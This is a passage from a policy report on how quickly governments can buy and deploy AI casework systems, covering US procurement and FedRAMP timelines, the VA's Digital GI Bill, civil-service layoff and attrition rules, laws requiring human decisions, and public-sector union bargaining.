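The computers of the 1960s and 1980s mostly took over calculating, storing and retyping. In 1994 GAO found that a disability claim could pass through 26 people and take up to 155 days, although staff spent only about 13 hours working on it. Removing the retyping could save only part of those 13 hours. Language models can also summarise medical records and draft decisions, the kind of work that Paschell and Willis thought safest from machines. This is the strongest reason to expect a larger effect this time, so the Treasury's saving of under 0.3% a year probably understates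 what AI could do.

Some of the old obstacles have also gone. SSA had to install terminals and build a national network before any representative could type in a claim. Most officials now have a computer and a connection, which is how Britain could try out Copilot on such a scale. But an AI agent that decides claims would still have to work with an agency's core systems, which were what delayed SSA. In 1982 it had millions of lines of patched software, none of it documented to federal standards. Language models can help to rewrite such code, which might shorten a similar delay, but the agency would still have to test the result on payments that people live on.

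AI projects are likely to repeat other patterns from the earlier ones. The York office found that a tool that removes one person's task can lengthen another's, and this could happen to officials who must check an AI summary before signing a decision. SSA's pilots also suggest that savings will vary widely between offices with the same software, so an agency would need far more than two test sites to estimate national savings.

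In the 1960s only large organisations had computers, so automation made it cheaper for the government to process a claim but no easier for a citizen to write one. AI makes claims both cheaper to process and easier to write. Some governments already report surges in complaints and appeals, which could absorb savings that SSA would have kept in the 1960s.

AI may also create different jobs from those that earlier computers created. The Treasury needed key-punch operators because its machines could not read paper. AI systems can, so they should not create that kind of work, but reviewing their output could become a new source of clerical jobs. If real offices followed the pattern of the redesigned British jobs described earlier, this checking would use up the whole saving on administration, whereas the Treasury's computers saved one post in three.

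## How long does it take an agency to buy and install AI?

A government office can give its staff a chat assistant within months of deciding to buy one, but a system that processes or decides cases takes years. The larger savings described earlier depend on these case systems.

Once a working AI model exists, an agency goes through six stages before its casework changes. It finds the money, signs a contract, checks security, connects the system to its old software and records, runs a pilot, and reorganises the work around the new tool. An agency adopting a chat assistant shortens or skips most of these stages because staff can paste text into the assistant.

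### Money and contracts

Federal budgeting starts so early that an agency needing new money for a system would have to describe it in spring 2027 to start paying for it in October 2028. Suppliers will have replaced their models several times by the later date. The Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal IT projects, is one way around this wait. Brookings reports that the fund has paid for more than 60 projects at 34 agencies, including $51 million of AI-related work. Agencies generally have to repay the money, which discourages some from applying.

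The agency must then award a contract. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (GAO, 2026) reports that senior leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) said this can take two years under the standard federal rules. They blamed compulsory market research and an approval process that can last a year. They were complaining about the rules, so two years is probably a bad case. For defence contracts and orders of $50 million or more, GAO found a shorter median of 255 days from the invitation to bid to the award in fiscal 2022, up from 185 days in 2019. For those between $250,000 and $50 million, the median was 29 days. These figures leave out the market research that comes before the invitation.

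Agencies can save time by ordering under an existing contract, but they must accept its terms. The Federal Emergency Management Agency did this to get an AI tool for drafting local disaster plans, because a new contract would have missed its deadlines. The existing contract gave the agency no way to make the supplier test the tool after the award. The agency had retired the tool by February 2026, though not necessarily for that reason.

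Two April 2025 memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, set the current American rules for how agencies use AI (M-25-21) and buy it (M-25-22). Under M-25-22, contracts must address data ownership, privacy and dependence on a single supplier, and agencies should test products before buying them, all of which adds work before a contract is signed. The memorandum also provides for guides to faster types of contract and a shared library of standard clauses. The four agencies whose purchases GAO examined had no system for collecting the lessons needed to fill that library, and GAO thought it was too soon to tell which purchasing methods work best.

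The bulk deals have had a clearer effect. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, added ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to its list of preapproved products. Days later it announced deals for ChatGPT and Claude at $1 each, FedScoop reported. GSA also runs USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to models from several companies. It pays for USAi by usage instead of buying licences because it doesn't expect most employees to use the platform much.

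There is less evidence that agencies now award larger contracts faster. Bloomberg Government's *IT Buying Consolidation Slows Use of Governmentwide Contracts* (2026) found that agencies slowed new awards in fiscal 2025 and spent more through existing contracts while the White House moved purchasing to GSA.

European governments have also introduced chat assistants quickly. British departments could run large trials of Copilot because it came inside office software, and France began a national rollout just over six months after starting its trial. Britain's Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, gave departments more freedom to design their own tenders. If VA's two years were typical, a department that began a large tender that month would not yet have signed the contract, so the Act has had little time to speed up purchases of case systems.

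### Security authorisation

American agencies need two security approvals before they put their records into a commercial cloud service. FedRAMP, a programme that GSA runs, first reviews the service on behalf of the whole government. An official at each agency then decides whether the service is safe enough for that agency's purpose.

The first approval used to be a serious obstacle. FedRAMP (2025) reported that at the start of fiscal 2025 its final review alone took more than a year, and suppliers could expect the whole process to take two to three years. A supplier also needed an agency sponsor, so authorisation could not begin until an agency wanted the product. In 13 years the programme had approved just over 350 services.

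FedRAMP approved 144 cloud services in fiscal 2025 and cut its final review to under 30 days, according to its *Timeline*. It did this partly by moving nearly all its staff to the backlog and partly by changing the purpose of the review. Reviewers used to try to eliminate all risk, but now they check that agencies have the information to judge the risk themselves. Some of the time saved may therefore have become extra work for agencies, but nobody appears to have measured this.

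FedRAMP also created a fast lane for chat assistants in August 2025, open to suppliers that could meet its requirements within two months. It added ChatGPT to the fast lane on 2 September, and OpenAI planned to finish the lowest level of authorisation by early November. A six-week government shutdown began on 1 October. At the end of December, GSA still expected the first three approvals in January, according to its *AI in action* (2025). OpenAI (2026) announced authorisation at the next level, Moderate, on 27 April 2026.

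ChatGPT took nearly eight months from entering the fast lane to reaching Moderate, much longer than planned but far less than the two to three years it used to take. Its $1 deal came first, and the purchase was the shortest part of the process. Agencies that buy it now can reuse the security evidence, but each must still make its own decision.

*FedRAMP 20x* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the new path opened to all suppliers in August 2026 and produced its first full certification at the equivalent of Moderate on 29 October. The path does not yet cover the most sensitive systems, but for most administrative work security review should no longer add years, because a supplier can complete it while agencies prepare their tenders.

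### Connecting to old systems

VA's replacement of its student benefits software is a well-documented recent example of how long a case system takes to install. In March 2021, VA signed a $453 million contract with Accenture Federal Services for the new platform, called the Digital GI Bill, and expected it to work by April 2024. VA later moved the date to July 2026, according to Government Executive (2024), extending the project from three years to more than five.

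VA's inspector general blamed unclear contract requirements and unrealistic expectations. Poor planning contributed to about $479 million in additional costs, slightly more than the value of the original contract. VA's own explanation, in GovCIO's *Digital GI Bill Automation Speeds VA Benefits Delivery*, lists old systems written in COBOL (a programming language from around 1960), changes required by new laws and court rulings, and outside systems that were not ready on time. AI could speed up work on the old code, but it would not prevent Congress from changing the rules during the project.

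The platform did eventually automate most of these claims. Nextgov's *Digital GI bill delays are a reflection of VA's IT management problem* (2026) reports that by December 2025 VA was handling 65% of them without staff and had processed 37% more claims since 2021. Medill on the Hill's *Millions spent, benefits delayed* (2026) reports that the average claim took 5.6 days in early 2026, and that VA put the accuracy of automated claims at 97%. At the same hearing, a witness described a student who had gone nearly three months without benefits and had lost her car.

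If officials had handled every claim in 2021, the number needing a person would have fallen by 52%, because the total grew by 37% and only 35% of the larger total, or 48% of the original number, still needed one. Staff hours would have fallen by at most this much, because the older software may already have handled some claims and the remaining ones are probably harder. VA compared the savings with the cost of hiring new staff, which suggests that the system let it avoid hiring rather than cut posts.

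Much of this automation probably follows fixed rules and needs no language model. Student benefits suit it unusually well because a typical claim depends on whether someone is enrolled and for how many hours. Disability claims depend instead on medical records, and VA has been trying to replace its main health records system for over two decades. Thomas (2026), in *VA Disability Benefits*, told Congress that three attempts had failed and that a fourth had been under way since 2017.

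### Pilots and redesign

In December 2021, VA began testing an automated tool for its disability staff in Boise, Idaho. The tool finds blood pressure readings and medication in a veteran's treatment records and puts them in a summary sheet, according to VA's inspector general. By September 2023, 21 months later, it was running at 16 sites and had processed under 8% of the country's high blood pressure claims. The inspector general found errors in 27% of claims, according to *VA's Automated Benefits System Made Errors* (2023), and VA replied that the tool was still at an early stage.

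After several years, the tool has spread to more than 170 diagnostic codes. The War Horse reports that officials still make the final decision, so the tool can only shorten the time a claim takes.

Agencies have to run long pilots partly because they cannot rely on anyone else's tests. The benchmark review by Rystrøm and colleagues also cites research showing that more than 80% of benchmarks report only whether an answer is exactly right, and not what it cost. A benefits office would need to know the accuracy, the cost and whether the decision meets the law. Thomas reports that VA's inspector general found legal or procedural faults in almost all the automated decisions and letters it reviewed on service-connected death benefits, mainly in the notices that the law requires. A decision can have such faults even when the payment is correct, and if claimants can challenge it on that ground,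 officials will have to handle the case again.

Some pilots also fail. Three of the 13 AI purchases that GAO studied had ended by February 2026. One was a VA tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicide risk. The department retired it before it entered regular use because it added too little to existing tools. GAO did not choose its sample to represent all purchases, but forecasters who assume that every announced system will reach operation will be too optimistic.

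No source gives a typical duration for the last stage, redesigning the work. This stage can overlap with the pilot, but an agency cannot sensibly move staff until it knows which cases the system handles well. The stages overlap in other ways too.

| Stage | Documented duration | What can happen at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Budget request | About 18 months before the fiscal year | Planning the tender |
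| Tender and contract | 255 days for large defence contracts, up to 2 years at VA | Security review |
| Security review | 2–3 years before the reforms, nearly 8 months for ChatGPT | Tender, connection to old systems |
| Connection to old systems | 3 years planned and over 5 expected for VA's platform | Early pilots |
| Pilot | 21 months to reach under 8% of one type of claim at VA | Connection, first redesign |

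### What the AI inventories show

Most federal AI uses with a known stage were still pilots or plans in 2025. Brookings found that five large agencies accounted for more than half of all federal AI uses. Agencies with more than 15,000 employees reported an average of 211 uses, compared with 48 for midsize agencies and five for small ones.

The agencies that report the most AI uses don't necessarily have the most claims work. According to Thomas, VA reported 367 uses in December 2025, up from 40 in 2023. Nearly half of its 2025 uses support health care. SSA, which mainly handles claims, reported only about 33, though these counts don't reflect the size of each system.

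Agencies flagged 445 uses in 2025 as "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. A system that decides benefits would normally be in this group. OMB requires testing, impact assessments, monitoring and a way to appeal for such uses, but more than 85% of those already deployed lacked some of the required information. Agencies can evidently start using AI before the paperwork is complete, so the rules probably slow adoption less than they would if agencies had to meet every requirement first. Agencies that start early may have to correct their systems later, as VA now has to do with its death benefits.

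Outsiders cannot reliably use the inventories to measure the time from pilot to operation directly, because many entries have no permanent identifier for following a single use from one year to the next.

### Supplier risk

AI suppliers can also become unavailable for political reasons. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the first American company it had given that label, after a dispute over surveillance, military uses and the perceived politics of its models. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

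A 19-day interruption is more serious for an office that has reorganised its work around a model than for someone who uses a chat assistant. In the earlier example, an agent closes 40% of an office's million claims a year. The interruption would leave about 21,000 claims unprocessed, roughly two and a half days' work for each of the 800 remaining staff, which the office could clear with overtime. A permanent ban would be much worse, because the agency would have to install another model and test it on real cases. Prudent agencies will therefore keep a second tested model or some spare staff, and either one reduces the saving.

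Governments may also prefer suppliers from their own country. M-25-22 favours American AI, which does little to limit American agencies' choices because most of the leading companies are American. A European government that favoured domestic AI would have fewer models to choose from and might have to accept a weaker one or wait longer.

### Is procurement the main limit?

Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed said traditional purchasing was too slow for AI. The bulk deals have largely solved this problem for chat assistants. For case systems, the Digital GI Bill project suggests that purchasing is only part of the delay. VA needed nearly five years after awarding the contract to reach 65% automation. If the award had taken two years, procurement would account for about 30% of the total time.

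Staff cuts might instead speed up purchasing, because an office that has lost a fifth of its people needs help sooner. Some evidence fits this view. The bulk deals and faster security reviews arrived in the same year as the federal job cuts, and FedRAMP cleared its backlog with a smaller budget. But the same administration ordered both the cuts and the reforms, so the timing does not show that one caused the other.

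Staff cuts can also remove the people who install the systems. FedRAMP described hiring and keeping qualified staff as its biggest risk, and entered fiscal 2026 with nearly ten vacancies that it could not fill during the hiring freeze. Officials at all five agencies told GAO that they lacked technical experts. The government posted only 160 full-time jobs explicitly requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and Brookings' April 2026 report. Many AI specialists hired in 2024 were still on probation when the cuts began, which made them easier to dismiss. Brookings adds that linking AI to job cuts may make remaining staff reluctant to adopt it.

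Staff cuts probably speed up the purchase of simple tools, which need little expertise to install. But the cuts are more likely to delay case systems, which need people who understand both the old software and the benefit rules.

### From purchase decision to changed staffing need

The table gives a rough estimate of how many years each stage adds to buying and installing a case system, after allowing for overlap. Security review adds no time because it can run alongside the other work.

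| Stage | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and contract | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Connection to old systems | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Pilot | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Expansion and redesign | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **3** | **5** | **8** |

In the fast case, the agency already has the money, orders under an existing contract, and automates one simple kind of claim on fairly modern software. In the slow case, it needs a new appropriation and has delays like VA's. The Digital GI Bill would fall between the middle and slow cases, at about six to seven years, if the contract award took one to two years. The middle case is a little quicker because the Digital GI Bill project had well-known management failures and AI should make old code easier to replace. These estimates are judgements based on a handful of American projects, and the individual rows are less certain than the totals.

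Chat assistants could change staffing needs within one to two years. Managers would spend most of that time combining small savings in staff time into whole posts. If the trials described earlier are a good guide, staffing needs would change by a few per cent at most.

A case system that an agency decides to buy today will probably start to reduce the staff needed in three to eight years, between late 2029 and late 2034, and most likely in about five. A forecast for 2030 should therefore rest mainly on systems that agencies have already bought. The Dutch cabinet plans to set out its AI goals in early 2027. If it chose its case systems then, they would typically start to reduce the staff needed in 2032, three years before its deadline for cutting 25,000 posts.

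## How fast does civil-service law let staff numbers fall?

An agency that needs fewer staff hours still needs a lawful way to cut staff. It can leave posts empty when people go, pay people to leave, lay them off, or move them into a category with weaker protection. Civil-service law rarely prevents large cuts, but it has more effect on who leaves. An agency can therefore shrink quickly if it doesn't mind which posts it loses, but removing the particular posts that AI has made unnecessary takes much longer.

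### Four ways to shrink

GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) counts about 378,000 people who left 22 large US agencies in 2025, and how they left.

| Route | Time the rules require | Whom it removes | US departures in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring limits | None | Whoever happens to leave | 172,527 ordinary resignations and retirements |
| Paid or early exit | Up to eight months of paid leave in 2025 | Whoever accepts | 128,589 deferred resignations, 10,243 early retirements |
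| Layoff | 60 days' notice | The lowest-ranked staff in a chosen unit | 6,331 |
| Reclassification | Seven days | Nobody, until a manager dismisses them | None (about 8,000 staff reclassified in 2026) |

Hiring limits are the simplest way to reduce staff because they take nothing from current employees. In February 2025 President Trump ordered agencies, through Executive Order 14210, to hire no more than one person for every four who left, with exceptions for areas such as immigration enforcement and public safety. According to GAO data, agencies hired one for every three who left. Excluding the Department of Homeland Security, which hired nearly as many people as it lost, they hired one for every 3.4.

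Agencies' hiring ratios varied widely around the average. The Department of Veterans Affairs hired one person for every two who left, while SSA hired 91 people and lost 8,146. A forecaster who applied the official ratio to SSA would have expected about 2,000 hires. By June 2026 the administration had extended its general hiring freeze indefinitely.

Congress has capped buyouts for federal employees at $25,000 since the mid-1990s, and inflation has eroded their value so much that few people accept them, according to *Public comment* (Menchaca, 2026), a submission from the Niskanen Center, a think tank. The deferred resignation programme of 2025 got around the cap by paying salaries instead. Employees agreed to resign, and most stayed on paid leave until 30 September. An employee earning $75,000 a year who stopped work in early March received almost $44,000.

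### The ceiling that attrition imposes

Without layoffs or paid exits, staff numbers can fall only as fast as people leave. The leaving rate is the share of staff who go each year, and the refill rate is the share of their posts that the agency fills again:

**staff after n years = starting staff × (1 − leaving rate × (1 − refill rate))ⁿ**

If 6% of staff leave each year and the agency refills half of their posts, numbers fall by 3% a year.

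| Posts refilled (6% leaving) | Fall per year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 3.0% | 9% | 14% | 24% |
| One in four | 4.5% | 13% | 21% | 34% |
| None | 6.0% | 17% | 27% | 43% |

The Dutch plan requires staff numbers to fall by 1.9% a year, so at this leaving rate ministries could refill about two-thirds of their vacancies and still reach the target. To match New Zealand's fall of 4.9% a year, they could refill fewer than one in five.

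The leaving rate won't stay constant, though. New recruits tend to resign more often than settled staff, so an agency that stops hiring gradually loses the people most likely to go. Officials also stay when other employers aren't hiring, which could happen if AI reduces office jobs elsewhere. At a leaving rate of 4%, leaving every vacancy unfilled for nine years cuts staff by 31% instead of 43%. Some staff also leave one agency for another, which doesn't shrink the government as a whole.

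### Why leavers are seldom in the posts that AI affects

The formula treats all posts as interchangeable. Suppose an agency has 10,000 staff, of whom 2,000 process claims, and AI cuts the staff needed for claims by 30%, or 600 posts. That is 6% of the agency's staff, so under the formula the cut would take one year if the agency refilled no posts. But if people leave every unit at the same rate, only 120 of the year's 600 leavers come from claims. The agency has to replace the other 480, who include its lawyers and IT staff, and claims processing takes almost six years to lose 600 people.

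Retraining shortens the reduction a lot. If claims staff could fill a third of the vacancies elsewhere in the agency, it would take a little over two years. That depends on whether the vacancies are in the same town and whether a claims clerk can do the work, so a large agency with many similar offices should be able to move staff more easily than a small ministry.

Menchaca makes the same point about the hiring freeze, that a departure doesn't show whether the agency should refill the job. Freezes cut most from occupations with high turnover, such as nursing, while early retirement removes the most experienced staff. In the 1980s, uneven departures left some SSA field offices short of staff. Turnover can also help. If a chatbot took the calls at a telephone centre where many people resign each year, the agency could shrink the centre quickly.

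Menchaca adds that federal agencies already contract out much of their junior and coding work. Automation may therefore remove contractors' jobs first. An agency can let a contract lapse without the procedures that protect civil servants, and those job losses would not appear in its headcount.

### How a federal layoff works

A layoff in the US civil service is a reduction in force (RIF). OPM proposed new rules in *Reduction in Force* (2026) on 5 March, published the final version on 3 August and put it into effect on 2 September. Kupor (2026), in *Final Regulations on Reduction in Force*, sets out the procedure for agencies. (Scott Kupor is OPM's director.)

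An agency must have one of several reasons, including lack of work, shortage of funds or a reorganisation. AI could plausibly supply the first, but a budget cut serves just as well, so a RIF is not in itself evidence that AI has replaced anyone. The agency then works through these steps:

- It chooses a competitive area, usually an organisational unit, within which staff compete to stay. If it draws or changes the area less than 90 days before sending notices, OPM must approve.
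- It groups jobs that are close enough to be interchangeable, with the same grade and similar duties.
- It ranks the people in each group by points from their last three performance ratings. The top rating earns 7 points, the next two earn 5 and 3, and the lowest two earn nothing. Veterans get 3 extra points, or 5 if they have a serious service-connected disability. Type of tenure and then length of service break ties.
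- It releases the lowest-ranked people. Some have a right to a job held by someone who ranks below them, up to three grades down, or five for seriously disabled veterans.
- It gives at least 60 days' notice, or 30 with OPM's approval.

The main change is in how employees are ranked for layoffs. Under the new rules, a claims examiner with 22 years' service and three middling ratings scores 9, and would be laid off before a colleague with four years' service and ratings of 5, 4 and 4, who scores 17. The old rules gave more weight to tenure and service and would have kept the longer-serving examiner. Menchaca supports the change because the old order tended to remove recent recruits with the most marketable skills, which is a poor result when the reason for the layoff is new technology.

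He also explains why it might not work. OPM wants to limit how many people receive high ratings, and agencies could respond by rating nearly everyone 3. Most people would then score 9, and veteran status and length of service would decide who stays, much as before. Agencies have given nearly everyone the same rating in the past. A 1952 Senate report found that they rated more than 99% of staff "Satisfactory".

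The right to take a lower-ranked colleague's job means the person who leaves may not be the one whose work disappeared. However, an agency that abolishes every post in a competitive area within 180 days does not have to rank anyone or offer other jobs. An agency whose new software takes over a whole data-entry unit could use this exception and finish within months, but it would not help an agency where AI has saved each of 170 people half an hour a day.

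### Appeals

Employees can appeal within 30 days after a layoff takes effect, so an appeal does not delay the fall in staff. Until September, appeals went to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body. They now go to OPM, which wrote the rules, as Wagner (2026) reported in *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals*. According to OPM's *Reduction in Force Appeals Frequently Asked Questions*, OPM decides on the written record, holds a hearing only if it finds one necessary, and does not let employees demand documents beyond the agency's own file. Employees cannot take the decision to court.

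The layoff rules are still partly unsettled. The same FAQ says employees can't challenge a layoff through a union grievance, while Kupor's memorandum says that staff whose union contract covers layoffs generally must use that route. OPM has also corrected the new rules twice. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026), one correction restored two paragraphs that OPM had accidentally deleted from the definition of a "displaced" employee, which affects who gets priority for other jobs. If the rules survive in court, layoffs should become cheaper and less risky for agencies than they were in 2025.

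### Policy staff with weaker protection

Schedule Policy/Career is a new category for career officials whose posts influence policy, and agencies can dismiss them without the usual procedures or appeals. President Trump moved about 8,000 people into it on 3 June 2026, far fewer than the 50,000 first estimated (Bednar, 2026, *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*). Of these posts, 97% are at or above GS-15, the top grade of the main federal pay scale (Bednar, 2026). Agencies had seven days to notify the staff and update their records (Kupor, 2026, *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*).

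Staff in this category can therefore be removed quickly, but very few of them are administrative workers. The law limits the category to policy-making or confidential posts, which excludes jobs such as claims examiner. Bednar expects the administration to add more posts if it wins the lawsuits filed by unions and other groups. Even the full 50,000 would be about 2.5% of the federal workforce, mostly people whose work is hard to automate.

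### What happened to the ceiling in 2025

About 17.6% of staff left the 22 agencies in 2025, and the agencies replaced a third of them. With these rates, the formula gives a fall of 11.7%, close to the 11.3% that GAO recorded. That is nearly twice the fall that a 6% leaving rate would allow even with no hiring. GAO counts temporary staff among departures, so the normal leaving rate on its measure would be somewhat above 6%. Deferred resignations alone equalled 6% of the workforce, or roughly an extra year of normal attrition.

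Staff numbers fell sharply, then roughly levelled off. The 22 agencies had lost about 256,000 people by January 2026, and OPM puts the loss for the whole government at 258,000 by that September. Seasonal summer workers and differences between the two counts could hide a small further fall. The scheme also brought forward some departures that would have happened in 2026 and 2027, so departure rates may stay low for a while.

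A government could repeat a deferred-resignation offer. In July 2026 OPM, which had already shrunk by a third, made the offer again to its healthcare and insurance staff, as Heckman (2026) reported in *OPM shrinks its workforce by a third, seeks further staffing cuts*. In October it wrote the use of paid leave for "workforce realignment" into its regulations, according to Federal News Network's *OPM cements rule allowing paid leave for ‘workforce realignment’ reasons* (2026). The attrition ceiling is therefore a good guide for forecasts in ordinary years, but not after an election that brings in a government determined to cut staff.

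### What the courts stopped

Courts mainly affected layoffs and dismissals, which made up a small part of the total.

In May 2025 a federal judge in California paused large-scale layoffs at about 20 agencies. The Supreme Court lifted the pause two months later, in *Trump v. American Federation of Government Employees* (2025). The Court thought the government would probably succeed in defending the president's order, but did not decide whether any agency's layoff plan was lawful, as the ABA Journal reported. Opponents could therefore still challenge individual plans, and the case was still in progress in mid-2026.

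The mass firing of probationary staff, who are mostly new recruits, followed a similar course in the courts. Two courts ordered agencies to reinstate them, and higher courts suspended both orders. In September 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that OPM had no power to direct other agencies to fire the probationary staff, but he did not order reinstatement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Office Illegally Directed Worker Firings, Judge Rules* (2025). The government appealed.

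Opponents had the most success against the layoffs that agencies began during the autumn 2025 shutdown, because Congress acted as well as the courts. A judge paused those layoffs in October. The law that ended the shutdown then cancelled layoffs begun since 1 October and barred agencies from spending money on layoffs until 30 January 2026 (OPM, 2025, *Reduction in Force Actions Affected by the Continuing Appropriations Act, 2026*). In December Judge Susan Illston used that law to order the return of at least 500 people at five agencies (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Trump’s Shutdown Layoffs Paused Again by California Judge*). The administration withdrew the shutdown layoff policy in September 2026 as part of a settlement with unions (Heckman, 2026, *Shutdown mass-layoff policy rescinded as part of settlement with unions*).

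Later rulings have continued to block unusual methods of cutting staff. In October 2026 a judge stopped the Department of Agriculture from relocating about 2,600 employees or closing their offices while a lawsuit proceeds (Heckman 2026, *A judge just put USDA’s employee relocation plans on ice*). Relocation can cut staff indirectly, since employees who won't move have to resign. The same month another judge rejected the argument that the president's constitutional powers let him fire civil servants without following civil-service law (Wagner 2026, *Judge*).

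The courts barely restricted the largest source of staff reductions. A judge in Boston paused the deferred resignation offer for less than a week in February 2025, then let it proceed because the unions that had sued lacked standing. Voluntary exits are hard to challenge because the employees have agreed to leave.

### Britain, Germany and the Netherlands

British civil servants have less formal protection than American ones, but compulsory redundancy is still a last resort. Under the Cabinet Office's redundancy principles, a department with too many staff first restricts recruitment, tries to redeploy people and offers voluntary terms. The compensation scheme encourages people to accept, because voluntary leavers receive a month's pay for each year of service, up to 21 months, while people made compulsorily redundant receive at most 12 months' pay.

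These payments delay savings more than the procedure does. An official on £35,000 with 20 years' service would leave with about £58,000, which the department would recover in one to two years by no longer paying her salary and pension contributions. A department that must cut its budget by March 2029 therefore needs most of its paid departures to happen by 2027. The principles have not prevented large cuts. The civil service lost a fifth of its posts between 2010 and 2016, or about 3.7% a year, which is well within what attrition and voluntary exits can deliver together.

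Germany gives part of its public workforce much stronger tenure. Officials called *Beamte* have a special public-law status, usually for life, and the state cannot dismiss them for lack of work. It can transfer them to other posts when it reorganises an authority, and in limited cases retire them early on a reduced pension. Other public employees have ordinary contracts, but in western Germany the main collective agreement largely rules out redundancy for those over 40 with more than 15 years' service.

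The leaving rate for *Beamte* is therefore not much higher than the retirement rate. If a career lasts 40 years and ages are evenly spread, 2.5% retire each year. Leaving their posts unfilled for nine years would cut staff numbers by 20%, less than half of the 43% possible at a 6% leaving rate. Germany's public workforce is older than this assumes, so numbers could fall faster over the next decade.

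The Netherlands ended special status for most of its civil servants in January 2020. They now have ordinary employment contracts, and a ministry that wants to make someone redundant needs permission from the national employment agency, which checks that there is no suitable post elsewhere. The central government's collective agreement also gives staff a period of help finding other work before dismissal. These rules should not hinder the cut of 25,000 posts, because attrition can achieve it.

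### Laws that keep a person in the decision

Other laws limit substitution directly by requiring an official to make or review a decision, which sets a minimum number of staff hours per case. If AI does everything except a review that takes an official 30 minutes, the office that receives a million claims a year and has 1,000 staff still needs 333 people. If the law requires review only when the office refuses a claim, and it refuses 40% of them, it needs 133.

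US law gives no general right to a human decision, but some statutes come close. The Social Security Act requires SSA to make every reasonable effort to have a qualified doctor or psychologist review the medical evidence before the first decision on a disability claim. Food stamp law requires state staff who certify eligibility to be hired under merit rules. This has limited how far states can hand the work to contractors, and could make it harder to hand it to a supplier's AI agent.

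European law starts from the opposite position. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision with legal or similarly serious effects if it rests solely on automated processing. Governments can make exceptions by law if they add safeguards. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice read the article broadly in a case about the German credit-scoring company Schufa, holding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an official who approves whatever the AI recommends may not satisfy the law, so the 30 minutes in the example would be hard to cut to one.

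National rules differ in what they allow:

- Germany lets authorities issue fully automated decisions where a law permits it and the official would have no discretion or room for judgement. This suits tax assessments and simple allowances, but not most disability claims.
- France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2018 that the state may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control.
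- Britain has let a computer make social security decisions since 1998, provided an official is responsible for its operation. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the general limits on automated decisions, but kept stricter ones where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records.
- In Australia a court held in 2018 that a computer-generated letter from the tax office was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. Many Australian laws now state that a computer's decision counts as an official's.

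Legislatures can change such rules within a year or two, as Britain did in 2025, so the rules are a weaker barrier to automation than an agency's old software. They will probably last longest for decisions that go against the applicant or depend on medical evidence. These cases also take the most staff time, so an agency could automate most of its claims and still need a large share of its officials.

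## How far can unions slow or shape the change?

Public-sector unions can seldom stop a government from buying an AI system, and few have a legal say in how many people an agency employs. Unions can usually negotiate notice, retraining, transfers and the terms on which people leave, so they mostly influence who loses a job and when. A written ban on job losses from AI would also reduce how many people lose their jobs. New York State has something close to such a ban. Britain's largest civil service union is about to strike, and its demands include a similar one.

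### What the law lets unions bargain over

A 1978 law lets most American federal employees bargain collectively, but it reserves staff numbers, layoffs and contracting out for managers. Agencies may choose whether to bargain over the technology they use. President Biden ordered them to bargain over it in 2021, and President Trump revoked that order on the first day of his second term. Unions can still insist on bargaining over procedures and over help for employees harmed by a change. For example, a union could not veto a tool that summarises medical records, but it could bargain for training and for priority when other posts become vacant.

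The other countries give managers much the same freedom to choose, with different conditions attached.

| Employer | Who chooses the technology | What unions or staff bodies can get | Strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | The agency | Procedures, help for staff who are harmed | Illegal |
| New York State | The agency, within a law against displacing staff | Bargaining over effects on staff | Illegal |
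| British civil service | The department | Consultation, mostly by agreement | Legal after a ballot with 50% turnout |
| Canadian federal government | The government, after giving notice | Consultation, training | Legal, except for essential staff |
| Dutch ministries | The ministry, after asking its works council | A month's delay, a court challenge | Legal |

The Canadian government's main agreement with the Public Service Alliance of Canada has a clause, older than generative AI, that requires at least 180 days' written notice of technological change that will significantly affect jobs or working conditions. CUPE (2026), a union whose members mostly work in local public services, has asked a Senate committee for more, including funded AI training with union involvement and programmes for workers displaced by AI.

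In the Netherlands, employers must let their works council, which staff elect, advise on important new technology. If a ministry rejects the advice, it must wait a month before acting, and the council can go to court. Political decisions are exempt, but their effects on staff are not. A council therefore could not challenge the cabinet's 25,000 figure, but it could challenge how the tax office introduces a chatbot.

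Unions and central-government employers across Europe also signed an agreement on digitalisation in 2022. It would bind governments only if the EU made it law, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the European Commission doesn't have to propose such laws when unions and employers ask for them.

Public-sector bargaining rights vary especially widely among American states. North Carolina bans collective agreements with public employees, while New York requires public employers to bargain. New York's LOADinG Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024, also restricts automation directly. A state agency's use of automated decision-making may not cause employees to lose their positions or any of their ordinary hours, pay or benefits, and the agency may not transfer their existing duties to the system.

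Read strictly, the rule on duties would outlaw most substitution. The Act probably does less for posts that fall vacant, since nobody holds them. It covers state agencies, not the city workers whom the union DC 37 represents. Rodriguez (2026), in *Making AI Work for Labor*, writes that DC 37 "draws the line" where AI threatens to replace union jobs.

No one has reported any of these rules stopping or delaying an AI system in government casework. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is a useful test because it had a union contract for most of the years it spent building the Digital GI Bill platform. Neither VA nor its inspector general listed bargaining among the causes of that project's delays.

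### Federal bargaining rights since 2025

In March 2025 President Trump ended collective bargaining at most federal agencies on national security grounds. His order covered the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Treasury, which includes the IRS. Unions sued, and judges have since restored bargaining at some agencies.

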